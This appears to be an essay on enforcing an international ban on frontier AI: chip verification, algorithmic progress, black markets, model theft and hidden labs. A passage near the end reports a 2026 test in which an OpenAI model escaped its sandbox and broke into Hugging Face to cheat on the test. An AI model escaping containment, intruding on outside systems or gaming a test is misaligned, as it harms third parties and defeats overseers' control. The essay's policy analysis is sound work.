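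Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that inspections and satellite images would help but would struggle to find a well-hidden site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory, because few companies make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and one produces the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors have an easier task once a chip is in a declared data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that the most successful attempt to disguise training from power monitoring needed 93 percent more computing.

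Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement if they were determined enough, though most of the tools would take years to develop. Much of this research comes from organisations that want to restrict AI, including the one that published the draft agreement, so their doubts about detection deserve at least as much weight as their confidence in it.

### Better methods lower the number of chips

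*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that let developers reach the same AI capability with less computing power. It is the most serious problem for any ban that relies on counting chips, because a training run that needs a large data centre this year may fit in a small one a few years later.

Estimates differ widely on how fast the computing needed for a given performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed halved every 8.4 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly factor of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60. Its author, Peter Barnett, also co-wrote the draft agreement.

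The range matters a great deal. The next table starts with the 18,000 H100-equivalents in the example and asks when a two-year run of the same quality would fit on sixteen, the most that the draft would allow outside a registered site:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | H100-equivalents needed after three years | Years until sixteen are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5,300 | 17 |
| 3 times | 670 | 6.4 |
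| 6 times | 83 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | Less than 1 | 1.7 |

If the computing power needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, the project would need fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents after about six months, and satellites could no longer reliably detect it. After four years it would need only about 12 servers instead of the original 1,000. At the same black-market price and risk of seizure, their expected cost would be about $18 million. Many start-ups could raise that much, so the price of chips would no longer put the project out of their reach.

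Governments could respond by lowering the limits. To give the same protection after three years at that rate, the draft's limit on training would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and its limit on unregistered chips from sixteen H100-equivalents to less than one. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

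But progress might slow once large training runs stopped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a few major improvements save much more computing in large models than in small ones. Two of these, combined with the rapid growth in the size of training runs, may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. If so, a developer limited to small runs would benefit less, and the historical rate of progress would overstate how quickly small clusters become dangerous. This finding is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments.

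### AI is speeding up the research

Recent evidence from inside a leading company suggests the opposite. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of this acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

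The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Including other companies' models in the calculation lowers the estimate to 1.4. Well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors.

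METR measured how quickly models improve, not how quickly the computing needed for a given model falls. But if AI assistance doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3, and the project in the example would fit on sixteen H100s after about three years instead of six.

This creates a difficulty for the draft agreement, which would let people keep using existing models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If such a model could do AI research by itself, a small group could use it to find better methods without training anything large. Barnett therefore argues that governments would have to stop the development of models that can automate research, rather than wait for models that are directly dangerous. METR's findings suggest that today's models already do part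 of this work, at least with the support of Anthropic's staff and computers.

### Why the draft limits research too

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, steady progress would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing. Second, a single discovery could weaken it suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might discover a quite different kind of AI that doesn't need large clusters. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

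Such limits would be hard to verify. Scher (2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers would eventually need a larger cluster to test them. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code of all training on registered chips for new methods, so that a secret group couldn't use its discoveries there.

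Supporters expect the law itself to stop most of the research. *Why a research ban?*, also from the book's website, estimates that a ban on publishing better algorithms would stop almost every company and about 999 people in every 1,000. Scher guesses, more cautiously, that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and he calls the figure speculative.

If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a fall in effort to 10 percent would cut the yearly factor from 3 to about 1.12, and the project in the example would need more than 60 years to fit on sixteen H100s. Progress would probably slow less than that. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing the first ones to leave would reduce discoveries only slightly, and AI could replace some of the others. Parshall's calculation assumes a factor of 1.5 under a ban, so progress would continue at more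 than a third of its earlier pace.

Economists cannot tell how much Prohibition reduced drinking, so it offers only limited support for relying on respect for the law. AI researchers differ from drinkers in ways that should make a ban on frontier AI more effective. Most need a salary, expensive equipment and colleagues, and they can do other interesting work instead. The ban would also have to restrain only the thousands or tens of thousands of people who Scher estimates can contribute to frontier AI, whereas Prohibition had to restrain millions of drinkers.

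Critics object that the surveillance would be intrusive, and they doubt it would work. Scher's catalogue of possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie-detector tests and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government, but argue that superintelligence would be worse, because it might give permanent power to between one and ten people. This argument won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban, because they would see the surveillance as certain harm for little benefit.

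*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more basic objection to the approach from the scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. His argument is less convincing while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that a few firms make. It would become much stronger if progress continued until a handful of chips were enough.

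### Cutting a total and preventing a single case

Partial success is worth much less to an AI ban than to alcohol or drug enforcement. Cutting drinking by a third would count as a success for Prohibition, and BC Hydro's campaign against power theft was worthwhile even though some growers escaped. But if inspectors found four out of five secret AI projects, the fifth might still defeat the ban's purpose. Scher and colleagues say that anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone.

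A ban with this goal has to work for as long as the danger lasts, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. If the chance of a successful violation is 5 percent a year, a ban has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years without one. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require cutting the yearly risk to about 0.5 percent. No alcohol or drug ban has come close to stopping 99.5 percent of the trade, but the comparison is loose because those bans faced millions of buyers and an AI ban might face only a few capable violators.

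Not every violation would be fatal, however, because the draft's limits include a safety margin. A developer who exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP undetected would still be some way from superintelligence. Getting there would probably take many experiments and several large runs, each giving inspectors another chance to find the project. The margin shrinks as methods improve, which is another reason for the limits on research.

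A leaky ban could also be worth having if it delayed frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere. Even that delay could be a success for someone who believes a few more years of safety research would greatly reduce the danger, but not for someone who expects the problem to take decades.

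## Would a ban create a criminal market in more dangerous AI?

A ban on frontier training probably would not create a mass black market like those for liquor and cocaine, because legal models would give most people what they want. The greater danger is one hidden project or one stolen model, since a thief can copy a model as easily as any other file. Whether this danger is worse than legal frontier development depends mainly on how safe the legal developers are, and supporters and opponents of a ban disagree most about that.

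### The claim that a ban drives AI underground

Soon after the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, Castro (2025) argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports that the ban's opponents also think it would "drive research underground – or into the hands of less trustworthy state actors".

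Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) gives the fullest version of the claim. It predicts that research would move to China, that North Korea or Iran might pursue superintelligence in secret, and that criminals and terrorists might develop "black-market versions using leaked code or underground labs". It would oppose a ban even without these risks, because it holds that humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent successors.

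*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, contains a milder version of this argument. It lists underground research with lower safety standards among the possible drawbacks of a moratorium.

Some of these critics mean lawful development abroad rather than crime. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would apply only in the United States. Castro, by then president of the think tank ITIF, objected in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that China would not stop just because America did. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus was open to a temporary pause but called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind".

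Many supporters of a ban agree that a ban in one country would not be enough. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, want to prohibit superintelligence but reject a ban on new American data centres, partly because someone could still build dangerous AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bind both the United States and China. Critics of that kind of ban have to base their case on people and governments that break the law.

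### What would buyers want?

Drinkers in 1925 wanted alcohol, and near beer was a poor substitute. Few people want superintelligence for its own sake. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, and people may use a product they tell pollsters they oppose. But most AI customers want help with a task, such as writing a program, and existing models can often do it.

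The draft agreement would let people keep using those models. An illegal seller would therefore have to offer something better than the legal products, some of which are free to download.

Downloadable (open-weight) models are close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026 on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private-test figure may be more realistic because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen.

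Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But that revenue shows that many customers will pay for the best model even when a cheaper one is only months behind. Some might pay a great deal for a secret model that was years ahead.

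An illegal developer would have nothing to sell until its models were more capable than the legal ones, and large firms could not openly buy from it. It would also struggle to attract customers who care more about price than quality. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, which don't need the most capable system.

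Criminals want help that legal companies refuse to give, but downloadable models already provide much of it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily bypass these models' safeguards because nobody controls access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A gang that can download such a model has little reason to pay for a secret training run, unless it wants abilities that no defender has.

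Demand for illegal AI would be much higher if a ban also covered existing models. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can do this. If Schlangen reads the bill correctly, the bill would take away a product that people already use, as Prohibition did, and leave them with weaker substitutes. Illegal sellers would have customers on the first day and could copy existing models instead of training their own.

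### One stolen copy is enough

Someone who sells a copy of a model keeps the original, unlike a bootlegger who sells a bottle. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them anywhere in a little over two hours.

The buyer would not need a large data centre. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold a one-terabyte model. The draft agreement would allow sixteen outside a registered site.

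The price of a stolen model should fall quickly because every buyer can copy it and become a seller. In Becker and colleagues' formula, the legal cost of supplying another copy is close to zero, so the price covers little besides the seller's hiding and risk. Suppose a thief sells a stolen model for $10 million. The buyer could resell it for $1 million, and the next buyer for $100,000. The thief therefore has a reason to find one rich customer and charge a high price for the first sale.

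Drug dealers get repeat sales because their customers use up the product. Someone who stole an AI model could get repeat sales by keeping the model and charging people to use it over the internet. That would require chips, electricity and a connection to every customer, all of which the police could trace.

Copying thus limits what criminals can earn from a stolen model, but it also makes the theft almost impossible to undo. Police who seize 99 of 100 kilograms of cocaine leave only one to sell, but a single surviving copy of a model can replace every copy they delete. If everyone who has the model gives a copy to one new person each week, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute describes the risk of misuse from releasing the weights of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible".

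Even a developer that wanted to destroy a model could not prove it had done so. Barnett explains that training normally spreads many copies of the model across different chips and saves earlier versions. Developers can also extract weights from their own secure hardware more easily than outsiders can.

But a thief can only copy a model that someone has trained. When the old distilleries closed, newcomers made whiskey instead. If a ban prevented frontier training, however, thieves would have nothing more capable than today's models to steal, while legal development would give them a better one every few months. This is why Barnett wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being built rather than try to contain them afterwards.

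### Theft and bribery instead of turf wars

Drug gangs fight over street corners and smuggling routes because whoever controls them gets the business. AI sellers can reach customers anywhere through the internet, so they have no territory to defend. They still couldn't take disputes to court, and some might threaten debtors or informers. Thieves might also rob them of servers that cost $3 million each on the Chinese black market.

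Theft and bribery are more likely than gang warfare. In the earlier example, 1,000 smuggled servers had an expected cost of about $1.43 billion. A group that could get a finished model by bribing an employee with $50 million would save most of that sum. Chip smugglers already seem to use insiders, if the charges in Taiwan are correct.

Hiring scientists in secret would be harder. Barnett notes that fairly few researchers can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them.

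Governments are also the most likely to sponsor a hidden project. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The worst violence from an AI ban would therefore probably be a war started by a military attack on another country's data centres.

### Do chip limits lead to more efficient AI?

The iron law of prohibition holds for alcohol and drugs only in a limited form, but writers on internet forums about AI risk have proposed a similar law for AI. They compare AI developers to cannabis growers, who made the drug stronger during the drug war, and argue that developers with few chips would look for methods that get more out of each one. They say the leading companies neglect some of these methods because they can buy more chips instead. They conclude that a limit on large training runs would slow these companies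 for a while, but that many small, unknown groups might later reach the same level.

The comparison is inexact because a more efficient method lets more people build the same model, with fewer chips for inspectors to find, but does not make the model itself more dangerous the way a higher dose makes a drug more dangerous.

Chinese developers offer the best test, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Some of their results support the forum writers. Epoch AI judged in January 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, though Moonshot chose the tests.

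Other evidence suggests that efficiency is only part of the explanation. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, which made it by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025. If scarcity gave Chinese developers a growing advantage, the gap should have kept shrinking after that.

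Chinese developers also had more help than a hidden developer would have under a worldwide ban. They could buy weaker chips legally, smuggle better ones and, until November 2026, rent better ones abroad. They can also use *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers. If nobody legally trained new frontier models, a hidden developer would soon have no better model to learn from.

Companies try to save computing power even without a ban. The amount needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen severalfold a year, even as the supply of chips has grown. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Barnett adds that leading companies keep publishing ways to spread a training run across separate clusters. A secret developer could use those methods to divide a large run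 among sites too small for inspectors to notice.

The reward for an efficient method is larger in a legal industry. A company that spends $10 billion on computing would save $1 billion with a method that cut its needs by a tenth. A hidden project that spends $100 million would save only $10 million, whatever it paid per chip. The hidden project may need the method more, because it might have to stop otherwise, but it has less money to search for one and fewer chips to test it on.

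A ban on both large training runs and research would therefore probably greatly reduce the amount of AI work and turn what remained towards efficiency. A limit on training runs alone could have the effect the forum writers fear, because the leading companies would keep their staff and much of their money, and better methods would be their only legal way to compete.

### Would hidden developers be more careless?

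Hidden developers would probably test their models less. They could not invite an outside evaluator such as METR or publish their results for others to check. An employee worried about a model could not report it without admitting to a crime. Developers would also have a reason to hurry if they feared a raid. This is all inference, since nobody has found a secret frontier laboratory to study.

Legal AI companies have had serious failures too. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan describes a 2026 test in which an OpenAI model escaped from a supposedly secure environment. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced hacking. The model reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help it cheat on the test. Kaplan argues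 that the model had no goals of its own, because it went on to finish its assigned task.

Whatever the model's goals, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, both companies fixed the flaws and the public heard about it. A secret developer could not have warned anyone without revealing itself. But it would have an extra reason to keep its model off the internet, because an escape could expose the project. A developer that sold access to its model would have to take that risk.

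Unless governments set standards, companies that operate legally are also only as careful as they choose to be. In the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira, 2025), the former White House adviser Dean Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that might overthrow the US government. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that American law did not require companies to show that a superintelligent system was safe before releasing it. Ball pointed to lawsuits, but conceded that they are no answer to the largest disasters.

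Ball was more worried about a legal monopoly than a criminal market. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an authorised group could do so, and it might become "a global governmental cartel". Tegmark preferred safety standards, under which any company could go ahead if it convinced independent experts that its system was safe enough, and Marcus favours a similar rule. Either rule would give companies a legal route to more capable AI and less reason to work in secret.

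### A small illegal sector or a large legal race

Supporters of a ban accept that some work would continue in secret. *Why a research ban?* concedes that researchers might share results through a hidden network, and that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. But such a network would have little academic funding and no billions of dollars from companies, and police and intelligence agencies would be looking for it. Supporters consider this much safer than an open race, even if each hidden developer is more careless than a legal one.

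A ban could lower the overall risk even if hidden developers were more dangerous than legal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten legal companies each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. Now suppose that under a ban there is a 50 percent chance that one hidden project builds a superintelligence, and a 40 percent chance that it then loses control. The overall risk under the ban is 20 percent, even though a hidden project that builds one is four times as likely to lose control as each legal company.

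If each legal company had only a 1 percent chance of losing control, the risk from all ten would be about 10 percent, and the ban would double it. With the other numbers unchanged, the two policies would be equally dangerous if each legal company had a 2.2 percent chance of losing control.

The two sides would put very different numbers into this calculation. In his RUSI article, Browne says leading scientists see no technical means of controlling AI more intelligent than humans. If they are right, a careful company would fail to control such AI much as a careless one would, and the number and speed of projects would matter most.

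Mindplex and Kaplan assume that people can build advanced AI that stays under control and use it for protection. Mindplex suggests that a "good" superintelligence could find and stop bad ones, so a ban would remove the main defence along with the danger. This view has some support in hacking, where AISI argues that defenders have time to prepare during the months when only closed models have a new ability. If criminals had a secret model more capable than any legal one, they would get the new ability before defenders did.

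The comparison also depends on what safety researchers could learn during a ban. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, though it might not be enough. If Ball is right that researchers have to build superintelligence to learn how to make it safe, they would learn much less during a halt. A hidden project that succeeded twenty years later might then be almost as dangerous as one that succeeded today.
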